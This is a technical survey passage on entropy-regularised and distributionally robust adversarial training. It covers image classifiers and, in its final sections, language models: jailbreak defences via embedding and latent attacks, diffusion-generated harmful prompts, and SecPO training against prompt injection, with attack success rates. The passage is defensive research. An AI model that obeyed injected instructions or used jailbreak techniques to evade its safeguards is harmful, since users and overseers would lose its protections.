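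The weighting used in practice also departs from the theory, which weights each sample by exp(−cℓ), where c sets how strongly the Gibbs distribution favours high losses. These weights would cancel that preference exactly, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the weighted gradient converges to the gradient under the reference noise. With exact samples and full weights, the method would therefore be plain noise training. In practice, they replace c in the weights with about 0.001, which leaves the weights almost equal. The implemented method is therefore much closer to an entropy-regularised adversary than the theoretical version is.

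### Deep networks

Existing theorems prove that Langevin training approaches a stationary point of the Sinkhorn objective if the loss is smooth, a log-Sobolev inequality holds, and the sampler takes enough small steps. It is not known how accurate the procedure is for ReLU networks at useful temperatures with only ten steps. Ordinary adversarial training has a similar gap, since PGD gives only a lower bound on the highest loss in the ball, just as any distribution the Langevin attack produces gives a lower bound on the regularised worst case.

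One can measure progress on the ordinary problem by running a stronger attack and comparing losses. But in the entropy-regularised problem, the shortfall of a noisy attack is τ KL(Q ‖ G), which is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions because it includes the entropy of the attack's samples. The loss of the samples is not a substitute, because an attack that collapses onto one high peak can have a higher expected loss than the Gibbs distribution G and still be a worse solution.

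## Networks trained on perturbations drawn from a distribution

In the order-infinity form of adversarial training, an adversary facing a fixed network gains nothing by choosing its perturbations at random. Several training methods nevertheless have the adversary choose a distribution of perturbations for each image, and train the network on samples from it. One argument for this is that a random attack can be better when the attacker has to commit before the defender responds. Another is that a network trained on varied perturbations may also resist attacks that were not used in training.

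### Attackers who commit first

Suppose an image has two harmful perturbations and the defender has only two networks. Network A misclassifies the image only under the first perturbation, and network B only under the second. An attacker who knows which network is in use always succeeds. If the attacker must commit to one perturbation first, the defender can defeat it by using the network that resists it. But an attacker who picks between the perturbations at random with equal probability succeeds half the time against either network. The defender can hold the attacker to that rate, whichever perturbation is used, by picking between A and B in the same way for each query, so neither side gains by changing its strategy. The defender would not need to randomise if a third network resisted both perturbations.

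Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization Matters*, proved that this game has no equilibrium when attacker and classifier are both deterministic, and that under mild conditions a random choice among classifiers beats any single one. Their attacker is penalised for perturbing, unlike the attacker in Pydi and Jog's equilibrium result. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and proved that strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium always exist. They also gave algorithms for training a mixture of networks. One algorithm adds an entropy term to the attacker's problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, updated the networks, their mixing weights and the attacker's distribution together, and proved that this procedure converges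 to an equilibrium in the limit of infinitely small steps.

Mixtures of networks are hard to test. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD can fail against such a mixture even when it takes the randomness into account. Under an attack they designed for mixtures, the ones they tested were less robust than a single adversarially trained network. The early reports of large practical gains from mixtures therefore no longer hold, though the theory is unaffected.

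The equilibrium argument also gives little support to the other methods in this section. They train one deterministic network and recompute the attack after every weight update, so the attacker never has to commit to a fixed attack. Regniez, Gidel and Berard (2021) come closer to the setting of that argument in *A Distributional Robustness Perspective on Adversarial Training with the ∞-Wasserstein Distance*. They add an entropy term to the ∞-Wasserstein form of adversarial training and prove that there is exactly one optimal distribution of adversarial examples against a class of networks, such as all those with a given architecture. They sample from this distribution with Langevin steps and train the classifier on the samples.

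They report better robustness than the standard baseline, and training that is 200 times faster on MNIST and 8 times faster on CIFAR-10. Faster attack steps cannot explain the MNIST figure, because a Langevin step needs the same forward and backward pass as a PGD step. Even removing a forty-step attack would make each pass through the data only about 41 times faster. The rest of the speedup would have to come from fewer passes or a slower baseline.

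### Learning a distribution for each image

The argument about unseen attacks is based on cases like feature scattering, a 2019 training method. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) found that a network trained this way kept 70.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, but only 37.45% under an attack that pushes the network's internal features towards those of an image from another class. They suspected that training against one attack algorithm leaves much of the perturbation ball unexplored, since PGD runs from different starting points often end close together.

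Their remedy, adversarial distributional training, solves

min over θ of E[ max over Q of { E_Q[ ℓ(z + δ; θ) ] + τH(Q) } ],

where Q is a distribution of perturbations inside the ball and H(Q) = −E_Q[ ln Q(δ) ] is its entropy. Without the entropy bonus, the best Q puts all its probability on the worst perturbation, and the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

If ν is uniform on a ball of volume V, then KL(Q ‖ ν) = ln V − H(Q), so rewarding entropy is the same as penalising departures from uniform noise, apart from a constant. The objective is the entropy-regularised order-infinity problem that Wang, Gao and Xie later posed as a DRO problem. Dong and colleagues, however, call the method essentially different from DRO, because it looks for a distribution around each image and does not model a change in the data distribution. Bai and colleagues describe their Wasserstein training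 as conceptually close to this method, with the Wasserstein distance in place of the entropy term.

The simplest version learns a mean μ and a width σ for every colour value of every image:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number r for each colour value and set δ = ε tanh(μ + σr). Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays in the ball.
2. Compute the loss at the perturbed image plus τ times −ln Q(δ), and differentiate the sum with respect to μ and σ. The gradient passes through the sample because δ is a smooth function of both.
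3. Average over five draws, change μ and σ to increase the objective, and repeat seven times.
4. Update the network's weights on perturbations drawn from the final distribution.

With a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, draws of −1, 0 and 1 shift a colour value by 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2. For each colour value, the entropy estimate is

r²/2 + ½ ln 2π + ln σ + ln( 1 − tanh²(μ + σr) ) + ln ε.

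The term ln σ rewards wide noise, and the term with tanh discourages the distribution from crowding against the edge of the ball.

Five draws per step make this version nearly five times slower than PGD training. Two faster versions train a second network, a generator, which takes the image and two of its input gradients as input. One generator outputs μ and σ. The other also takes 64 random numbers and outputs a perturbation directly, so the distribution of perturbations can have any shape. No formula gives the entropy of this distribution, so a third network is trained to recover the random numbers from the perturbation, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on the entropy. Both generator versions are nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

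Dong and colleagues extend Danskin's theorem to distributions whose densities are bounded and vary at a limited rate. The version with μ and σ meets this condition if μ and σ stay within fixed limits, but Dong and colleagues could not prove that the generator that outputs perturbations directly meets it. The weight update also requires the best distribution to be unique. The entropy term guarantees this among all distributions on the ball, but not within the family that μ and σ can describe.

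### How much the entropy bonus does

Dong and colleagues set τ to 0.01. In the earlier example, an attack can raise a linear loss by 3, with each of 3,072 colour values contributing equally. At τ = 0.01, the exact worst-case distribution for that example would be close to uniform noise, and the value of the adversary's problem would rise by only about 0.05. Yet the learned distributions, when used as attacks, did about as much damage as 20-step PGD. The code probably averages the entropy over the colour values instead of summing it, which would lower the effective temperature to about 0.000003. At that temperature, the adversary in the example achieves 98% of the worst case.

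They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet at radius 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under each of FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, a momentum version of the iterated sign attack, a Carlini–Wagner-type margin attack and the feature attack.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
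| PGD, 7 steps | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| Learned mean and width | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
| Generator for mean and width | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| Generator for perturbations | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

Under all six attacks, the first version also gained 2.6 points over PGD training on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on SVHN at radius 4/255. Applying it to the TRADES loss with β = 6 raised accuracy from 52.64% to 54.21%.

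None of these tests used AutoAttack, but the other checks were fairly thorough for 2020. One used the learned distributions as an adaptive attack aimed at the method's own objective. This left the method's first version with 51.96% accuracy, compared with 52.18% under 20-step PGD. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone left it with 56.27%, compared with 54.37% for a network trained with PGD. Obfuscated gradients are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gain. However, AutoAttack often lowers accuracy by several points more than PGD does, so a gain of two points could shrink or disappear.

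The choice of baseline matters at least as much. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that the PGD networks were well below published results and that there were no repeated trials. The final paper includes a comparison using the improved training settings of Rice, Wong and Kolter. With those settings, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack is 54.20% for PGD training and 55.01% for the learned distribution, so the gain falls from 2.3 points to 0.8.

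A second reviewer pointed out that the new method also trains against only one attack, although that attack works on distributions, and was still unsure after the authors' reply that the method would resist future attacks. A third noticed that the network trained with no entropy bonus did about as well as those trained with one. The reviewer suggested that a generator shared across all images might not collapse to single points, and asked for the same test on the version with a separate distribution for each image. Dong and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that a larger τ generally helps until it becomes too large.

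They cite the distances between perturbations as evidence of diversity. On an ordinary network, perturbations from the learned distribution had an average Euclidean distance of 1.95 from each other, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. But distance is a poor measure of variety in thousands of dimensions. The easiest way for the adversary to raise entropy is to spread out the colour values that hardly affect the loss, so two samples can be far apart and still exploit the same weakness. The version with μ and σ also places all its samples around one centre.

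A better test of the distribution's effect is to compare against a generator that outputs a single perturbation per image, a method Chen and colleagues had proposed. Dong and colleagues could not reproduce the published results, so they retrained that method with their own settings and the same network designs. It scored 47.14% under 100-step PGD, compared with 51.26% for the generator of means and widths. This suggests that training on a distribution helps when a generator makes the attack, perhaps because the noise stops the classifier from learning patterns in the generator's perturbations. The gain over a well-trained PGD network is much smaller.

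### A distribution from duality

In adversarial distributional training, the distribution is part of the design. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, derive one from the ordinary worst-case problem. They minimise the loss on unaltered images subject to a limit on the adversarial risk. The derivation for a single image goes as follows:

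1. The highest loss in the ball is the smallest number t with t ≥ ℓ(δ) for every allowed δ. This replaces one maximum with infinitely many constraints, which is why the problem is called semi-infinite.
2. Duality gives each constraint a price Q(δ) ≥ 0 and adds the priced violations to the objective, which becomes t + ∫ Q(δ)( ℓ(δ) − t ) dδ.
3. Collecting the terms in t gives ∫ Q(δ)ℓ(δ) dδ + t( 1 − ∫ Q(δ) dδ ). Since t can be any number, the minimum over t is finite only if the prices integrate to one.
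4. The prices therefore form a probability distribution over perturbations, and the dual problem is to choose the one with the highest expected loss.

In the formulation so far, the best distribution can still put all its probability on a single point. Robey and colleagues restrict the search to densities whose square has a finite integral, which rules this out. The solution has a density proportional to max(ℓ(δ) − μ, 0) for some threshold μ. This is also the worst-case distribution under quadratic regularisation, the variant of the entropy penalty that gives no weight to low-loss perturbations.

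Finding μ for each image is awkward, so in practice the method sets it to zero. The density is then proportional to the loss ℓ, and Langevin steps can sample from it by following the gradient of ln ℓ. A second multiplier, on the adversarial-risk constraint, rises when that risk is above its limit and falls when it is below. This sets the balance between unaltered and attacked images automatically, whereas TRADES needs a hand-picked β.

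Setting the threshold to zero makes the target distribution differ very little from uniform noise. In the linear example, if the loss at the original image is 1, the loss under uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Weighting each perturbation by its loss raises the average by only 0.001, whereas an attack could raise it by 3. An exact sampler would therefore amount to plain noise training. The paper's sampler has an adjustable temperature, and as the temperature approaches zero, its steps become ordinary gradient ascent on ln ℓ, which has the same peaks as ℓ. Any strength the attack has beyond plain noise therefore probably comes from this ascent and not from the distribution that the duality argument produced.

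### ATENT and the size of its noise

Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) proposed ATENT (adversarial training with entropy) in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*. They adapted it from Entropy-SGD, which averages over nearby weights to find flat regions of the training loss. Entropy-SGD itself did not improve adversarial robustness on MNIST, where its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of radius 2 was 19.12%, compared with 19.40% for ordinary training.

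ATENT averages over nearby inputs instead. For ℓ2 attacks, it aims to sample perturbations from the Gibbs distribution with density proportional to

exp( ℓ(δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖₂² ),

where γ sets the price of distance. This is the worst-case distribution of penalised Sinkhorn DRO at temperature 1. The algorithm starts from a random perturbation, takes between 10 and 40 Langevin steps, and updates the weights using a running average of the losses along the way. The last step gets nine tenths of the weight in this average.

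For ℓ∞ attacks, the distance penalty depends only on the colour value that has moved furthest, and training with it failed to converge. Jagatap and colleagues dropped the penalty and clipped at the last step instead.

They set out to minimise the expected loss under the Gibbs distribution. The gradient of this loss with respect to the weights includes the covariance term from the section on entropy, because the distribution changes with the weights. Their appendix treats the normalising constant as fixed and so gives the gradient as E_G[ (1 + ℓ)∇ℓ ]. The correct expression is E_G[ (1 + ℓ − E_G[ℓ])∇ℓ ]. The algorithm uses neither expression and instead averages ∇ℓ over the samples. With exact samples, it would therefore minimise the entropy-regularised value, which is the distributionally robust objective.

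The samples are far from exact, however. The Langevin step multiplies its noise by 0.001, which reduces the noise variance, and therefore the temperature, to a millionth of the intended value. On MNIST, the noise from all forty steps adds up to a length of roughly 0.1, compared with an attack radius of 2. ATENT in these experiments is gradient ascent with a distance penalty and very little noise, much like WRM with a random start. The method could not have worked at the intended temperature, because with the MNIST setting γ = 0.05, the reference noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

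On MNIST, ATENT had 77.21% accuracy under 40-step PGD at ℓ2 radius 2, compared with 76.08% for TRADES and 72.94% for PGD training. The results for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 are below. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear to find a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.

| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | MART | ATENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
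| None | 87.30% | 84.92% | 84.17% | 85.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% | 56.61% | 57.39% | 57.23% |
| Carlini–Wagner type | 49.27% | 62.67% | 54.53% | 62.34% |
| DeepFool | not reported | 58.15% | 55.89% | 57.21% |

With early stopping, PGD training reaches 56.80% in the second row. In the 2022 journal version, Jagatap and colleagues argue that ATENT generalises better across attacks, on the grounds that it is always among the best two methods. But it is second in all three attack rows, and its margin over early-stopped PGD training is 0.4 points. They also tried different stopping points and reported the best robust accuracy, which favours ATENT if they did not do the same for the other methods.

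The tests are also weak. A margin-based attack should usually reduce accuracy at least as much as PGD on cross-entropy, but here it left TRADES with 6.1 points more accuracy than PGD did, and ATENT with 5.1 points more. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack. The one adaptive test attacked the ATENT network with ATENT's own sampler, which was weaker than PGD, clearly so at the larger radius. The sampler left 59.69% accuracy at radius 8/255 and 47.53% at 12/255, while PGD left 57.23% and 39.37%.

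One set of experiments, which trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for randomised smoothing, did use substantial noise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 per colour value at each step. Under PGD at ℓ2 radius 0.435, ATENT scored 64.53% and a version of TRADES built for smoothing scored 61.03%, but ATENT was three points less accurate on unaltered images. TRADES had higher certified accuracy on the same architecture, at 58.1% compared with 55.4% for ATENT.

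### Probabilistic adversarial training

In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that samples harmful perturbations but aims for probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations that leave the prediction correct. They define a victim distribution V over all images, with density exp(cℓ)/Z, which favours images that the network gets wrong. The reference noise ν favours images close to the original. Their intuition is that adversarial examples lie where the two overlap, so training should push them apart. They prove that

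probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − ( ln Z − H(ν) − KL(ν ‖ V) )/m,

where m is the lowest value of cℓ at any misclassified input. Training is supposed to increase the right-hand side by raising the divergence while keeping Z small.

Three lines of algebra simplify the bound:

1. By definition, KL(ν ‖ V) = E_ν[ ln ν ] − E_ν[ ln V ]. The first average is −H(ν).
2. Since ln V = cℓ − ln Z, the divergence equals −H(ν) − cE_ν[ℓ] + ln Z.
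3. In the bracket of the bound, both ln Z and H(ν) cancel, which leaves cE_ν[ℓ].

The bound is therefore 1 − cE_ν[ℓ]/m, which no longer depends on the victim distribution. With cross-entropy, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct label has at most half the probability. The chance of an error under noise is at most the average noisy loss divided by 0.69. This is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small. For example, an average noisy loss of 0.07 guarantees about 90% probabilistic robustness.

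Plain noise training minimises this average. The method's full weights, exp(−cℓ), give the same objective because they cancel the tilt towards high losses that an entropy-regularised adversary would keep.

In practice the weights use β = 0.001 in place of c = 0.42, because the algorithm draws one perturbation for each of many images and the full weights would favour the easiest ones. The paper's appendix shows that with exact samples and large batches, the weight update then follows the gradient of

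(1/(c − β)) ln E_ν[ exp((c − β)ℓ) ],

averaged over the images with slightly less weight on vulnerable ones. This is the log-exponential formula with a temperature of about 2.4, so the practical version has a distributionally robust objective after all. It also gives a valid lower bound on probabilistic robustness, but a looser one than the average noisy loss. The theory favours plain noise training, and the experiments include no such network.

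Their sampler does not reach this target either. The distance penalty corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.29 per colour value, which is wider than the whole range from black to white, so a draw would look like static even after restricting it to valid colours. But the algorithm adds noise of only 0.001 per step with a step size of 0.3, which implies a temperature for the loss of about 0.000004 instead of 2.4. The pull towards the original image shrinks the distance to it by 18% per step, so 100 steps bring a random starting image close to the original. The result is close to a deterministic attack with a squared-distance penalty, as in WRM.

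The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two noise scales, calculated from 100 random draws per image.

| Data and training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
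| CIFAR-100, PGD | 54.50% | 22.48% | 89.27% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 53.56% | 26.74% | 89.07% | 56.24% |
| CIFAR-100, probabilistic | 53.54% | 17.50% | 90.77% | 59.78% |

The new method has the highest probabilistic robustness at all four noise scales, on both data sets and with both network designs. At the largest scale, it leads the next best method by 0.3 to 3.5 points. These scores seem to cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, since they exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. Multiplying each score by that accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images on which the network is robust to the noise. On CIFAR-10 at scale 0.1, this share is 78.8% for the new method and 79.4% for clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on pairs of training images. At scale 0.2, the new method leads by 66.5% to 65.6%.

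These networks are 5 to 15 points less accurate under PGD attack than networks trained with PGD. They were tested only against 20-step PGD and 20-step Carlini–Wagner attacks, not AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, so the true loss of robustness could be larger. Each epoch on CIFAR-10 took about seven minutes on a recent graphics processor.

The lower PGD accuracy is more likely due to a difference between the training and test attacks than to the weights. The training attack limits the Euclidean size of a perturbation, while the test attack limits its ℓ∞ size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the weights, which they say stop the network from concentrating on extreme cases. But with β = 0.001, a perturbation with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. When they removed the weights, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 32.15%, almost the same as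 before.

They also credit the weights with raising probabilistic robustness, and report a gain of 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 with the larger network at scale 0.2. For the smaller network, the corresponding scores were 59.78% with the weights and 59.83% without them. When the weights were added to plain FGSM training, PGD accuracy rose from 0.00% to 42.63% for the larger network on CIFAR-10, but did not improve for the other three combinations of network and dataset. The most likely explanation is that one training run avoided catastrophic overfitting by chance.

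## Perturbation training for language models

Adversarial training for chat models usually aims to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The model receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Small gradient steps cannot work on the text itself, because a token can only be replaced with another token, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

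### From tokens to embeddings

Attacking text directly means searching through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. A common search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then runs the model on each candidate. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation this takes in R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks. Each attack took 2,565 forward passes, and one weight update took 1,568 seconds. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the amount of computation as the reason for attacking embeddings instead.

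A language model's first layer replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B). Everything after that layer is differentiable. Xhonneux and colleagues add an adversarial shift δᵢ to each token's embedding, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The attack takes ten gradient steps, and a weight update takes 3.2 seconds.

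Users can't type such a perturbation, because a shifted embedding generally matches no token. The training therefore helps only if robustness to shifted embeddings carries over to real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies whether it does in a simplified attention model, which is trained on perturbed embeddings and is then attacked through its original inputs. Those inputs are also continuous vectors, so the theory doesn't cover the step from embeddings to discrete tokens.

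### One training step

Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. Write p(y | x + δ) for the probability that the model gives to y after the embeddings of x have shifted by δ. One step of the method goes like this:

1. Take ten gradient steps in δ that raise log p(ŷ | x + δ), keeping each token's shift inside its ball. This is PGD aimed at a chosen answer.
2. Hold δ fixed and compute the loss −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ). Lowering it makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
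3. Add −log p(yᵤ | xᵤ), where xᵤ is an ordinary request and yᵤ a useful answer to it.
4. Take a gradient step on the weights.

Without the third line, a model could score well by refusing everything. The harmful-answer term also has no lower limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues nearly flatten the loss past a cut-off. Their second algorithm, CAPO, does not need ordinary requests, because it compares the trained model's probabilities of y and ŷ with the original model's, which discourages large departures from the original.

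The perturbations seem to matter, since fine-tuning the Gemma model with the CAPO loss but no attack did not make it more robust. A single full-size attack step worked about as well as ten. Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models.

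Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model refused requests phrased as commands, as most of the training prompts were, but often complied with polite versions. For example, the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered a dangerous question that began with "Could you please".

### Hidden layers and random noise

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden activations, because a failure may be easier to trigger there than by finding the right input words. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) used attacks that raise the loss on the desired answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) instead used attacks aimed at a specific harmful answer, and perturbed four layers at once with a separate size limit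 on the perturbation in each layer.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared this method with plain refusal training on Llama-3-8B. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training and 3.3% after this method. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 63.9% after refusal training and 61.3% after this method. The method also perturbed the embeddings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers.

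Casper and colleagues also trained on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, a control that most of the image experiments lacked. For an image classifier, all the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness came from adversarial perturbations. For a text classifier, adversarial perturbations were better only where the trade-off was most balanced. Elsewhere, random perturbations or embedding attacks sometimes did as well.

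This is a surprisingly good result for random noise. If the loss were linear in the embeddings of a 20-token prompt, with equally large gradients at each token, a random shift would typically change the loss 0.35% as much as the worst shift of the same size. Some of the benefit on text may therefore come from the fine-tuning that all the methods share rather than the perturbations.

More recent work uses randomness in other ways. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text when the model answers, a defence similar to randomised smoothing. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) randomise how text is split into tokens during training. They found that random splits lowered the accuracy of a normally trained one-billion-weight Llama model by 29.8%, and that training on random splits improved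 robustness to both random and adversarial splits. Neither paper compares random with adversarial embedding noise in training.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, examine why a model may withstand a complex optimised attack but comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. They trace this to two errors in adversarial training. The attack may miss the worst perturbation of a training prompt, and the training prompts may cover only a small part of what people can write. They argue that earlier methods dealt with the first error and neglected the second.

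Hu and colleagues address this by generating many different prompts that lead to the same harmful answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it produces answers from prompts. A diffusion language model can fill in missing tokens in any order, so researchers can give it the answer and have it fill in the prompt. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts this way, ran the target model on each, and kept the 16 that a judge model scored as most harmful.

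They then trained on these 1,600 prompts with embedding attacks:

min over θ of E over ŷ and x [ max over δ of ( log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ) ] + c · E over xᵤ [ KL( p₀ ‖ p ) ].

The last term, weighted by c, keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model p₀. The adversarial distributional training of Dong and colleagues is a different method with a similar name. It learns a distribution of perturbations for each image.

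The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B across 100 harmful requests. The last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. MixAT trains on both token and embedding attacks.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
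| Embedding attacks | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Distributional Adversarial Training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Only the full method does reasonably well against every attack. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 75% with MixAT to 18%. But nearly all of the improvement over MixAT comes from the diffusion prompts, which the attacker generates in the same way as the training prompts. Without those prompts, MixAT on Llama fails on at most 10 of the 100 requests and the new method on at least 8. The main tests include neither translations nor past-tense requests, so they don't directly test whether the method fixes the failures that motivated it.

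The ablations support the choice of prompts more convincingly. Training on 16 diffusion prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the success rate of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts gave only 39% robustness to these attacks, which was worse than training on one effective prompt. The 16 most effective prompts gave 78% at a similar level of helpfulness.

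### SecPO and prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to ignore these instructions. It builds on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another while staying close to its original behaviour.

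Let x be the clean input, x′ the same input with an injection, y an answer to the user's request and ŷ an answer that obeys the injection. The SecPO loss is

−ln σ( β ln[ p(y | x′)/p₀(y | x) ] − β ln[ p(ŷ | x′)/p₀(ŷ | x) ] ),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). DPO uses x′ in the denominators as well, which ties the new model to what the undefended model does when under attack. SecPO ties it to what the undefended model does without an attack.

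For each example, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction but differ in size. If β = 0.1 and an injection shifts the original model's log-odds by 20 towards ŷ, the SecPO gradient is 1.8 times as large as the DPO gradient at the start of training, and 5.7 times as large once the quantity inside σ has reached 3 for DPO. SecPO therefore continues to train the model on the injections that most affected the original model after DPO has largely stopped doing so.

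Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, one language model proposed injections and another judged the results, and the best of 240 attempts went into training. They ran this search while training Llama-3.1-8B and reused the resulting injections for Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows success rates for two attacks not used in training. One is a genetic search that gets up to 800 attempts per example, and the other is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that gets ten.

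| Loss and training injections | Llama, genetic | Llama, trained attacker | Qwen, genetic | Qwen, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed templates | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| DPO, optimised | 29.2% | 23.5% | 60.9% | 6.5% |
| SecPO, optimised | 12.3% | 7.0% | 13.3% | 1.8% |

Both changes help, and average scores on six ordinary benchmarks stayed within a point of the undefended models' scores. The benefit also extended to agents that use tools. In 80 test cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, the genetic attack succeeded 63 times against Meta-SecAlign on Qwen and 7 times against SecPO. Many of the injections that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task.

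SecPO's attacks consist of real text. Chen and colleagues also tried training with embedding attacks, inserting ten freely adjustable embeddings into each injection and using DPO as the loss. After this training, fixed-template attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed templates. In the worst case, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 46.5% to 25.9%. The comparison of attack success rates favours the baseline, which had trained on similar templates, and includes no adaptive attack, so it is weak evidence against embedding attacks in general. The loss of accuracy is a real problem, however.

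### Which parts are distributionally robust

Finding the worst-case loss inside an embedding ball is a separate problem for each prompt. By the order-infinity identity, the average of these losses over the data equals the worst-case expected loss over all distributions that can be reached by moving no token's embedding further than ε. Even with a perfect attack, the algorithm of Xhonneux and colleagues only approximates this problem, because its attack maximises the probability of the harmful answer, while the training loss also depends on the probability of the refusal.

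In Distributional Adversarial Training, the attack and the loss formally match, but the radius is ten million, so only the number of steps limits the attack. An exact attack could therefore replace all the embeddings in a prompt. For a given harmful answer, it would reach the same maximum loss from any two prompts of the same length, whatever their wording. The varied prompts help because the attack stops after 20 steps on Llama and 40 on Qwen.

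Sampling more prompts is a way to estimate the data distribution. Hu and colleagues prove that the robust loss on diffusion prompts differs from the robust loss on real prompts by at most 2Mη. M bounds the size of the loss, and η is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which lies between 0 and 1. The theorem defines no ambiguity set, and no adversary chooses the distribution. It also doesn't cover the filtering. Even if the diffusion model were perfect, keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 would put η at about 0.98, making the bound nearly uninformative.

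The filter is closer to distributionally robust optimisation. Keeping the worst 1.6% of draws gives the worst case over all distributions whose density is at most 62.5 times that of the diffusion model. But Hu and colleagues select the prompts once, using a judge's scores for the original model, whereas distributionally robust optimisation would reselect them as the weights change, using the training loss.

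Chen and colleagues describe each SecPO batch as an average over the distribution of injections that their attack produces, again with no ambiguity set. The search approximates a separate worst case for each example, using a judge's score in place of the loss. For Qwen, the injections are fixed in advance, so this is ordinary training on a fixed data set. The extra weight on effective injections comes from the undefended model's responses, not from an adversary.

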